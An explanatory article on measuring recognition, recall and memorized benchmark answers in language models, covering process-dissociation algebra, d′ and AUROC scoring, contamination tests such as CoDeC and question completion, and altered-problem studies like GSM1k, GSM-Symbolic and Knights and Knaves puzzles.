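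The basic equations also leave out guessing. *Animacy enhances recollection but not familiarity* reports an experiment on memory for words that name living and nonliving things. For the nonliving things, participants answered "old" to 80% of studied words in the inclusion condition and 30% in the exclusion condition, the same figures as in the example above. But they also answered "old" to 16% and 13%, respectively, of words they had not studied. If they guessed "old" at the same rates for studied words that they neither recollected nor found familiar, the estimate of F falls from 0.60 to 0.53, while R falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

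### One kind of memory or two

Some theorists believe that recollection and familiarity are only degrees of a single memory strength. If they are right, the equations will still produce two numbers, but both will depend on that one strength.

Pratte and Rouder (2012), in *Assessing the Dissociability of Recollection and Familiarity in Recognition Memory*, tested this view in three experiments. They estimated recollection and familiarity from people's confidence in their answers rather than from inclusion and exclusion conditions, so their results bear more directly on whether there are two processes than on Jacoby's equations.

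In the first experiment, 52 students studied 240 words. They typed a related word for half of them, which made them think about meaning, and counted the vowels in the other half. Each word appeared in either red lower-case letters or green capitals, and half the words kept the same appearance in the later test. Dual-process theory predicts that thinking about meaning will mainly help recollection, while matching the appearance will mainly help familiarity.

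The study task, either thinking about meaning or counting vowels, affected both estimates more than matching the appearance did. It changed the familiarity estimate by 0.52 on the d′ scale, three times as much as matching, which raised it from 1.07 to 1.24. It changed the recollection estimate by 0.34, compared with 0.02 for matching. A conventional analysis seemed to support the theory because matching raised familiarity and had no significant effect on recollection. But the same pattern would appear if the study task had a larger effect than matching on a single memory strength. Evidence for two processes would require matching to have the larger effect on familiarity.

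Pratte and Rouder then used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between words. In earlier work, they had found that averaging over both could make confidence intervals 80% too narrow. With the new model, estimates of recollection and familiarity rose and fell together across the three experiments, and Pratte and Rouder concluded that a single process explained the results more simply.

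They also explain how one process can look like two. As memory strength increases, the familiarity estimate might rise quickly at first and the recollection estimate mostly later. Slightly strengthening a weak memory would then seem to affect only familiarity, while strengthening a strong memory would seem to affect only recollection. Ingram, Mickes and Wixted (2012), in *Recollection Can Be Weak and Familiarity Can Be Strong*, note that a single scale can also fit almost all the results of studies that ask people whether they remember an event or just know that it happened.

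Andrew Yonelinas, a former student of Jacoby's, bases his case for two processes largely on studies of patients with brain damage. In *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Yonelinas, 2025), he recalls expecting that patients with amnesia would lose recollection but keep familiarity. His first study, of patients with extensive damage, found that both were impaired. He and his colleagues then tested patients whose brains had been short of oxygen after cardiac arrest, which had probably damaged mainly the hippocampus. These patients had trouble only with recollection. They had pacemakers and could not be scanned, so the researchers could not confirm the extent of the damage. Later studies of patients with more selective damage found the same impairment.

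A patient known as NB showed the opposite pattern: impaired familiarity but unimpaired recollection. Surgeons had removed part of NB's left perirhinal cortex, a region near the hippocampus, to treat epilepsy. Other researchers have since reported similar patients. A single memory strength does not easily explain why damage in one place would affect only recollection and damage in another only familiarity. Yonelinas accepts that any one method's assumptions can fail, and relies on agreement between several methods.

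The evidence from the brain is also disputed. Balota cites researchers who argue that the hippocampus and the perirhinal cortex each support both kinds of memory. He also describes John Wixted's compromise, in which recollection and familiarity are different processes but combine into a single strength before a person decides how to answer. This would fit both the brain-damage studies and Pratte and Rouder's results, but not Jacoby's equations, which assume that familiarity affects the answer only when recollection fails.

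### Applying the equations to a language model

No published study appears to have used process dissociation to measure memory in a language model. *Memory GAPS* (2024) used a list of 48 words to compare recognition and recall in a small model, and *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could distinguish facts they had studied from rearranged versions. Neither appears to have used inclusion and exclusion conditions. *Evoking User Memory* (2026) borrows the terms recollection and familiarity for a system that looks up stored information about a user. The system takes its "familiarity" path when a first search finds close enough matches, which does not measure what a model has memorized.

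To replicate Jacoby's experiment faithfully, researchers would train a model on two batches of invented names. They would then ask it to accept names from either batch in one condition, and only names from the second batch in the other. This seems feasible, because Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger's model learned to report which batch a name came from.

For benchmarks, it matters more whether a model remembers an answer or works it out. Jacoby had studied this question in people. In *Larry Jacoby*, Roediger (2026) recommends a 1978 paper by Jacoby on the difference between solving a problem again and remembering its solution. Researchers can apply the same kind of algebra to a test if they change each problem so that its correct answer is different. Reasoning and a memorized answer then both give the right result on the original problems, as in the inclusion condition, but give different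 results on the altered ones, as in the exclusion condition.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers 90% of the original problems correctly and gives the old answer to 20% of the altered ones. Let C be the probability that its reasoning succeeds and M the probability that it retrieves a memorized answer. The calculation also requires an assumption about what the model does when both happen. Jacoby instructed his participants to reject words they recollected, but nothing equivalent determines which answer a model will give.

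If reasoning wins whenever it succeeds, the equations have the same form as Jacoby's:

Correct on originals = C + M(1 − C) = 0.90

Old answer on altered problems = M(1 − C) = 0.20

These give C = 0.70 and M = 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. If the memorized answer wins whenever the model retrieves it, the equations become:

Correct on originals = M + C(1 − M) = 0.90

Old answer on altered problems = M = 0.20

Now M is only 0.20, and C = 0.70/0.80 = 0.875.

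Both versions give 70% as the share of altered problems that the model answers correctly, so that share can't show which version is right. In the first version, the share is C = 0.70. In the second, it is C(1 − M) = 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70. Both versions also leave 10% for other wrong answers, so testing more problems of the same two kinds would not help.

Contamination inflates the score much more in the first version than in the second. In the first, the model has memorized two-thirds of the answers and would score 70% without them, so memory adds 20 percentage points to its score. In the second, it has memorized one-fifth, and memory adds only 2.5 points. Researchers could distinguish the two with a reference set of new, equally difficult problems that the model cannot have seen. The model should score about 70% on these if the first version is right and 87.5% if the second is.

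On multiple-choice problems with four options, a model that can neither remember nor work out the answer will sometimes pick the old answer by chance. If it guesses at random in those cases, the first version gives M = 0.56 instead of 0.67, while C stays at 0.70. Chance matches are rarer when the model has to write its own answer, but it can also overlook the change and correctly solve the original problem. The equations then count the old answer as memory, even though the model reached it by reasoning. The early-read hypothesis raised a similar difficulty for the experiments with switched operators.

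Averaging over different problems can hide memorization. Suppose that half the problems on a test are well known, and that the model can solve 90% of these and has memorized 90% of the answers. For the obscure half, it can solve 50% and has memorized 10%. It has therefore memorized half of all the answers. If the model gives the reasoned answer whenever it can solve a problem, it will get 77% of the originals right and give the old answer to 7% of the altered problems. The equations then correctly give C = 0.70, but they give M = 0.07/0.30 ≈ 0.23 instead of 0.50. The estimate is too low because most of the memorized answers belong to problems that the model can also solve, so it rarely gives the old answer when those problems are altered. Analysing well-known and obscure problems separately would avoid this error, but researchers may not be able to tell which are which.

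Altering a problem can also make it harder, or change the wording enough that the model no longer retrieves the stored answer. The figures allow a partial check for this. In both versions, the share of altered problems answered correctly should equal the score on the originals minus the rate of old answers, which is 90% − 20% = 70% in the first example. If the model got only 60% right, at least one assumption shared by both versions must be wrong.

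## Testing what a language model recognises and what it can recall

In a recognition test, people study a list of items and later say which ones they have seen before. In a recall test, they produce the items themselves. Researchers have given language models versions of both tests. Some trained the models on the study items, so they knew what each model had seen. Others used benchmark questions and tried to infer from the results whether the questions had been in the training data.

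### Recognition, recall and forgetting in a controlled test

In an early study, *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), Emin Orhan gave 19 models a recognition test modelled on one for people. The models were small by current standards, with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. Orhan collected sentences from blog posts that were too recent to be in the models' training data. He trained each model on 600 of them, one to three times, and kept another 600 as foils, which the model had not seen. He scored a trial as correct if the model's loss was lower on a studied sentence than on a foil, without asking the model whether it had seen either one.

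For the recall test, Orhan gave each model the first half of a studied sentence and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. He also ran both tests with lists of random words from *Moby-Dick* and with scrambled letters.

| Times trained on each item | Recognition | Recall of ordinary sentences | Recall of random words or letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Very high in almost all models | Far from perfect | Far from perfect |
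| Twice | Nearly perfect | Very high in the best models | Near chance |
| Three times | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect in most models | High in the best models |

The models could still accurately tell a studied sentence from an unstudied paraphrase, even when the two differed by a single word, such as "duty" in place of "obligation". They had therefore become familiar with the exact wording as well as the meaning.

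Orhan then continued training one of the models, GPT-J, on sentences from news articles. Its recall of the original sentences fell steeply over about the first ten updates to its weights and more slowly after that, although it could still reproduce a few sentences almost perfectly after 100,000 updates. Recall of the random word lists fell to chance after about ten updates, but the model still gave those lists a lower loss than new random lists, so it had kept some familiarity with lists it could no longer reproduce.

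The psychologist Roger Shepard ran a similar recognition test on people in 1967. After one exposure, every model in Orhan's study was more accurate than Shepard's participants, even though Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler, which if anything should have helped the people. But Orhan searched for the training settings that produced the best memory, and he read each model's loss directly, whereas a person has to judge how familiar a sentence feels. The result shows how much a model can retain from one exposure under favourable conditions, not that it retains every sentence that appears once among billions of others.

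### Scoring a recognition test

Each of Orhan's trials paired an old sentence with a new one, so guessing would be right half the time. In many other tests, items appear one at a time and the answer is "old" or "new". In these tests, the hit rate (the share of old items called old) means little without the false-alarm rate (the share of new items called old).

*Memory GAPS* provides an example. Mistral 7B received a list of 48 words early in a conversation and later had to say whether particular words had been on it. It said yes to 46% of the words from the list, but also to 41% of unrelated words. In the original experiment with people, the figures were 71% and 18%. The measure d′ combines the two rates:

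d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the people, d′ is 0.55 − (−0.92) = 1.47. For Mistral, it is −0.10 − (−0.23) = 0.13, so the model could hardly distinguish the two kinds of word.

The result also depends on the foils. In the test of studied and rearranged facts in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, each fact placed a person in a location. As more facts shared the same person or place, the models still accepted nearly all the studied facts, but they also accepted more of the false combinations. The familiar people and places apparently made the new combinations seem already studied, much as familiar numbers did with Reder's switched problems.

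Loss is a number, so the tester has to choose a cut-off below which a text counts as old. Suppose three studied sentences have losses of 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4, and three new ones have losses of 2.9, 3.8 and 4.0. A cut-off of 2.7 gives two hits and no false alarms. A cut-off of 3.5 gives three hits and one false alarm. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. Psychologists also use the curve to estimate recollection and familiarity, as *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity* explains.

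The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random old item looks more familiar than a random new one. The example has nine possible pairs, and the studied sentence has the lower loss in eight of them. In the other pair, the studied sentence has a loss of 3.4 and the new one has a loss of 2.9. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

Orhan's accuracy with unrelated foils also estimates the AUROC, but his accuracy with paraphrases may be higher than the AUROC, because he compared each sentence only with its own paraphrase. For example, if one studied sentence has a loss of 2.0 and its paraphrase 2.3, while another has a loss of 4.0 and its paraphrase 4.3, the paired test gives a perfect score. Comparing every studied sentence with every paraphrase lowers the score to 75%, because the second sentence has a higher loss than the first paraphrase.

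### Was a text in the training data?

Computer scientists call this problem membership inference. The tester makes the same decision between old and new, where old items are texts from the training data and a false alarm is a text that the tester wrongly attributes to that data. This is much harder than Orhan's version because models now train on enormous collections of text, usually with only one pass over each document. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, note that most earlier methods fail under these conditions.

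When few items are contaminated, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in the training data, and a test has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% (a d′ of about 2). The test will flag 42 of the contaminated questions and 152 of the clean ones, so nearly four out of five flags will be wrong.

The simplest method is to treat a low loss as a sign that the model saw a text in training, but predictable text, such as stock phrases, has a low loss too. Orhan avoided this problem by choosing the training sentences at random, so the seen and unseen sentences were equally predictable on average. Benchmark questions don't end up on the web at random, so researchers have to correct for predictability in some other way.

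Evaluators can compare the model with another model that cannot have seen the text. Suppose that a common phrase has a loss of 1.5 in the first model and 1.6 in the second, and a test question has losses of 2.4 and 3.3. The first model's loss is 0.9 lower than the second's on the question but only 0.1 lower on the phrase, which suggests that the first model has seen the question. The first model's losses alone would make the phrase look more familiar. The two models need to be about equally capable, because a better model will also have a lower loss on questions that neither has seen.

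Researchers can also compare the text with new texts of the same kind, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages. Alternatively, they can estimate how predictable the text is with a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more. Zawalski and colleagues tested how well several methods separate whole datasets that a model has trained on from datasets it has not. Raw loss had an AUROC of 0.76, and correcting it with the compression program zlib raised this to 0.90.

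Recall tests need a comparison too. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, gave 21 models the name of a psychology questionnaire and an item number, and asked for the item's text. They scored how close each response was in meaning to the real item, with 1 as a perfect match. The models averaged 0.31, but a short definition of the trait that the item measures scored 0.32, so the average alone is not evidence of even partial recall. GPT-5 scored 0.56, so it probably did recall something about the particular items.

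### Completing a question from its opening

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut mathematics questions short and had models continue them. They were interested in Alibaba's Qwen models, which had done surprisingly well on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. This table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question word for word from its first 60%:

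| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME results make the best comparison because the questions come from the same competition and differ mainly in date. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out after the 2024 competition but before the 2025 one. When shown 80% of each question, Qwen also completed 17% of the 2025 questions, and Llama completed 10%. Some endings are evidently easy to guess, so completing a longer missing part is better evidence of memory.

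Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% of the answers right, compared with 72.2% when given the full questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 2.4% right from the partial questions, but comparing it with Qwen exaggerates the difference, because this version of Llama got only 1.6% right even with the full questions. The version trained to follow instructions got 15.0% right from the partial questions and 43.6% from the full ones. A model can sometimes answer an incomplete question because the missing part is easy to guess or doesn't affect the answer.

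A model that fails to complete questions may still have been trained on them. The base version of Qwen3-14B, trained only to continue text, completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each. The version trained further as an assistant completed only 7.4%, yet both versions answered 74% of the full questions correctly. The further training may have erased the model's memory of the wording, or it may have taught the model to respond to a partial question instead of continuing it.

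The researchers used contamination to explain why, in earlier work, Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose after training that rewarded its answers at random. When they repeated this training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers. This is plausible, but the new problems were long arithmetic expressions, very different from those in MATH-500, and that difference could also have affected the results. Some of the gain on MATH-500 came from the prompt format. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its chat format and 72.2% without it.

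### Guessing a masked option

Researchers can also hide a small part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) did this with 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They hid one wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the exact text of the hidden one. Wrong options suit this test because subject knowledge is not enough to work out which mistakes the question's writer chose to include. In a second task, they hid one long word in the question itself.

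On average, the six models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options exactly and at least half the words in 45.8%. They supplied the exact missing word in 47.4% of questions. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a question as memorized if the model supplied the word or at least half of the option, and an average of 72.5% of questions met this test. A web search for the same questions found both matching wording and the answer for only 13.8%.

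The 72.5% figure is probably much too high. The researchers compared their results with random guessing, which would almost never produce the right word. But a model that has never seen a question can still use the rest of the sentence to fill a gap. It can sometimes work out a missing answer option too. Some MMLU questions offer "True, True", "True, False", "False, True" and "False, False", so any three of the options reveal the fourth. The researchers did not run the test on new questions in the same style, which would have shown how often the models succeed on questions they have not seen.

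Han and colleagues had the same difficulty when they hid the key word in questionnaire items. On a questionnaire about personal values, even models with scores near the lowest filled in about 41% of the hidden words correctly. Either the items are easy to complete or nearly all the models had seen them. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no model that they knew had not seen the items.

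The results for DeepSeek-R1 also look doubtful. It reproduced at least half the words of 76.6% of the hidden options, more than any other model, but never produced an exact option or an exact missing word. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as the model remembering the questions' meaning but not their wording. But a scoring problem could produce the same pattern if the program compared the hidden text with a long response that included the model's reasoning, because such a response would contain many matching words but would not match exactly. In another part of the study, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, which also suggests a scoring problem.

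### Adding an example from the same dataset

Zawalski and colleagues developed a recognition test that needs no second model. They call it Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC. The tester measures the average log-probability of the tokens in a text, first with the text alone and then with another text from the same dataset in front of it. A higher log-probability means that the model is more confident. The change for a text x is:

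Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the share of texts for which Δ is negative, meaning that the added example made the model less confident.

If a dataset is new to a model, an example shows the model what the texts in it are like. Pythia 1.4B had not trained on GSM8K, and it became more confident about a problem on the number of students in a class when a problem about tickets to a ball game came first. If the model has trained on the dataset, it already knows the style, and the example may interfere with the word sequence it has memorized. Pythia had trained on physics abstracts, and it became less confident about one abstract when another came first.

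Across 13 models, CoDeC separated datasets the models had trained on from datasets they had not, with an AUROC of 0.999. The two groups also contained different kinds of text, which weakens this result. The first group was mostly broad collections such as Wikipedia and code from GitHub, while the second included benchmarks, individual books and a system log. An example may help a model more when all the texts in a dataset are alike, whether or not the model has trained on them. Zawalski and colleagues also trained four models further on particular datasets, and the scores for those datasets consistently rose above 90%. This is stronger evidence because the texts were the same before and after training.

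Qwen2.5's developers deliberately trained the models on GSM8K's practice questions but removed material that overlapped heavily with the test questions. On Zawalski and colleagues' contamination test, one small Qwen2.5 model scored 100% on the practice questions and 27% on the test questions. The largest model, with 72 billion weights, scored only 45% on the practice questions. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination, so their test would have missed this case. They suggest that larger models depend less on memorized text. If so, a low score does not show that a large model has never seen the questions.

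CoDeC can also raise false alarms. Datasets that a model has not seen can score up to 60% if their texts have little in common, and every dataset scored over 99% with GPT-OSS 20B because the model tended to end the text and start a chat. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. Qwen3-4B had a CoDeC score of 45.9% on MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, and 28.2% on GSM8K. Pythia 1.4B, whose training data are older than both benchmarks, scored 14.9% and 1.3%. The differences suggest that Qwen3-4B had trained on these questions or similar ones. CoDeC measures confidence in a text and never checks an answer, so the paper's further conclusion that recall is enough to solve much of MATH does not follow.

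### When the wording changes

Completion tests and masked-word tests depend on exact wording, so they can miss contamination if a model has trained only on a reworded version of a question. Tests based on raw loss are probably less sensitive in this case too, since Orhan's models had a lower loss on sentences they had trained on than on paraphrases of those sentences.

CoDeC handles rewording better. When Zawalski and colleagues trained Pythia on reworded benchmark questions, its CoDeC scores on the original questions still rose sharply. But CoDeC cannot reliably tell whether a model trained on the test questions themselves or on similar material. After they trained the model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC scores were also high on MMLU questions it had not seen.

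Changes of format are more of a problem for CoDeC, because added labels or altered spacing lower the score even for texts that the model was trained on. This may explain another of Senatorov and colleagues' results. They made a version of GSM8K that kept the stories but redefined the arithmetic operations in the prompt. All five models had a CoDeC score of 0% on this version, including one that had scored 78.1% on the original. The models were still familiar with the stories, but the added example probably showed them the new format and so made the next question easier to predict.

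A tester can also reword the questions and see whether accuracy falls. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions without changing the answers. The average accuracy of the six models they tested fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, although GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. They attribute the average fall to reliance on familiar wording. But rewording can also make a question less clear, and they did not measure its effect on questions that the models had never seen.

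### Recalling a question and answering it

None of these tests can show that a model used its memory of a question to answer it. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each AIME 2024 question, it completed 17 of the 30 word for word. Given the full questions, it solved only four. So it could recall the ending of at least 13 questions that it did not solve.

A correct answer to a partial question is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the question, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest, wrote out a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. It must have recalled the question, because the part it was given doesn't specify what to solve. It could then have recalled the answer too, or worked it out by counting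 the divisors of 24 other than 1. The same uncertainty applies when a model reproduces a published fix for a software bug.

Orhan similarly points out that recognition tests cannot show what a model remembers about a sentence or which features it uses to tell the sentence from a foil. To find out whether a stored answer affects the response, researchers have to change the test, for example by preventing the model from writing out its working or by altering the problem so that the stored answer is wrong.

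## Changing a known problem so that the memorized answer is wrong

Researchers have altered logic puzzles, arithmetic problems and exam questions so that a memorized answer is no longer correct, and most have measured how far accuracy falls. The specific wrong answers a model gives are usually better evidence of why it failed than the size of that drop.

### A logic puzzle and its altered version

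Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used Knights and Knaves puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. Each person in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight.

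Jacob's statement implies that Oliver is a knight. If Oliver were a knave, Jacob's statement would amount to "I am a knave", which neither a knight nor a knave can say. Since Oliver is a knight, his own statement is true, so Jacob is a knave.

In the altered version, Oliver says that he and Jacob are both knights. Oliver must still be a knight, for the same reason as before, but now Jacob is a knight too. A model that answers from memory will still call Jacob a knave.

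Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates such puzzles with two to eight people. It alters a puzzle by replacing one person's statement, or part of that statement, and keeps the new puzzle only if it has exactly one solution and that solution differs from the original. The program can also change the wording without changing the logic, for example by using unusual names, reordering the statements or calling the two groups saints and sinners.

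### A score for memorization

To measure memorization, Xie and colleagues combine accuracy on the original puzzles with consistency, which is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration:

Memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but solves the altered versions of only 60 of those 90. Its consistency is 60/90 = 0.67, and its score is 0.90 × (1 − 0.67) = 0.30. The score is the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form, here (90 − 60)/100.

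A low score is evidence of reasoning only if accuracy is high. A model that solves 5 of the 100 originals cannot score above 0.05, even if it memorized all five answers.

The score also counts ordinary mistakes as memorization. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and has a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, original or altered. It will solve 70% of the originals and fail on the altered versions of 30% of those, which gives a score of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. With a 50% chance, the score would be 0.25. A score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the same model's score on puzzles it has not trained on.

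### Memorizing old puzzles and solving new ones

Without special training, these puzzles were hard for the models of 2024. None except OpenAI's o1 solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. Xie and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, giving them worked solutions in some runs and only the answers in others.

GPT-4o mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles with three or five people. On eight-person training puzzles, its memorization score reached about 50%, which means that it solved the original version but not the changed one for about half of the puzzles. The models were generally more accurate on training puzzles than on new ones, but less consistent when the puzzles changed. On three-person puzzles, however, they were about as consistent on training puzzles as on new ones, so memorization is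 a weaker explanation for their failures there.

Changing the wording usually lowered accuracy less than changing the logic, but accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers swapped the roles so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. Llama 3 8B had a memorization score of about 80% on this test, so it had solved at least 80% of the same puzzles in their usual form. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definition because they associate knights with honesty. If so, the main cause was a fixed assumption about knights rather than a stored answer to a particular puzzle, although the score cannot distinguish between the two.

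The same training also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of people. After GPT-4o mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from about 1% to 52%, which stored answers cannot explain. A random guess would have a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

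As training continued, the memorization score on the training puzzles rose, but the models also became more consistent. Both could rise because accuracy was rising too, so a higher score does not mean that the model reasons less than before. For example, a model might at first solve 40% of the originals with a consistency of 50%, and later solve all of them with a consistency of 70%. Its memorization score would rise from 0.20 to 0.30, while the share of puzzles it solved in both forms would rise from 20% to 70%.

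### New school problems to match the old ones

Knights and Knaves puzzles suit this kind of test because a program can generate and check them. Earlier in 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues used a more laborious method to look for contamination in GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from a language model, and called the set GSM1k.

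The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K on number of solution steps and answer size. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. GSM1k was therefore about as difficult as GSM8K, or slightly easier, and could serve as a reference set.

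Models were up to 8% less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, though this explained only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36).

A model with a gap can still do more than repeat answers. Phi-2 was 6% less accurate on the new problems but solved more than half of them. The training data may also be contaminated even when there is no gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developers took special care over the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that Mistral Large could solve the problems whether or not it had seen them.

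### The same problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. It also included a set of problems that each contain an irrelevant clause. In one problem from this set, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

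The researchers tested 25 models, including these six:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-trained) | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-trained) | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

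Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

The results with new names and numbers are too weak to support this conclusion. Each model's score on the originals comes from only 100 problems, so it is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, roughly the size of its drop. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov tested each of the 25 models separately in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) and found a significant difference for only four. Three did worse on the new versions and one did better. Analyzing the models in groups of seven gave weak evidence of a general decline.

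Two of the four significant results also depend on doubtful figures. The published table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-trained version the same score on the new problems, although they differed by 17 points on the originals. It does the same for the two versions of Llama 3 8B, which differed by 13 points. One score in each pair may be a copying error.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the results are significant for most of the models they checked under their own test, which treats each model's score on the original problems as exact. They accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Those assumptions seem better suited to a general claim about reasoning, because a different choice of 100 problems would have given different scores.

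The new versions may also be harder. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys but the new versions had between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original ones. That 4.5-point difference is about three quarters as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

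In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a more sensitive method, which groups each original problem with its altered versions to account for some problems being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models. The altered problems contained larger numbers on the whole, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight.

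The remaining drops had more than one cause. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so it was probably weak at arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B did worse only with the original prompt format, and the only explanation Długosz and colleagues found was patterns learned in training. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion weights, and none was recent by 2026.

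### Water jars and practised methods

A practised method can also lead people to overlook an easier one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with problems about measuring water. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solver fills the 127-unit jar, then pours from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, leaving 100 units (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Participants solved several problems that required this method.

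They then had to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3 = 20. Most participants who had practised the long method used it, while people who hadn't usually found the short one. In a later problem, the jars held 28, 76 and 3 units and the target was 25. The long method gives 42, and many of those who had practised it failed to find 28 − 3 = 25.

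These participants had no stored answers to the new problems, so a stored method must have misled them. On the first of the two problems, the method still gave the right amount, and only their working showed that they had used it. To detect a practised method from a model's answers alone, researchers need a problem like the second, where the method fails.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a similar test, in which the researchers altered well-known puzzles to make them trivial. For example, the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river becomes trivial if the boat can carry all three at once. Most of the models' responses contained traces of the original puzzle or its solution. Even models that reason at length before answering gave the original solution about a fifth of the time.

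All the models did better when the researchers moved the trivial puzzles into a different setting without changing their logic. This rules out the explanation that the puzzles were too hard, so the familiar wording must have caused at least some of the errors. It could have triggered the old solution or led the models to treat the prompt as a misquotation of the original puzzle.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

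A model may fail on an altered problem because it retrieves the old answer, applies a familiar method that no longer works, or treats the change as a mistake, or because the new problem is harder. A well-chosen alteration can make some of these causes produce distinct wrong answers.

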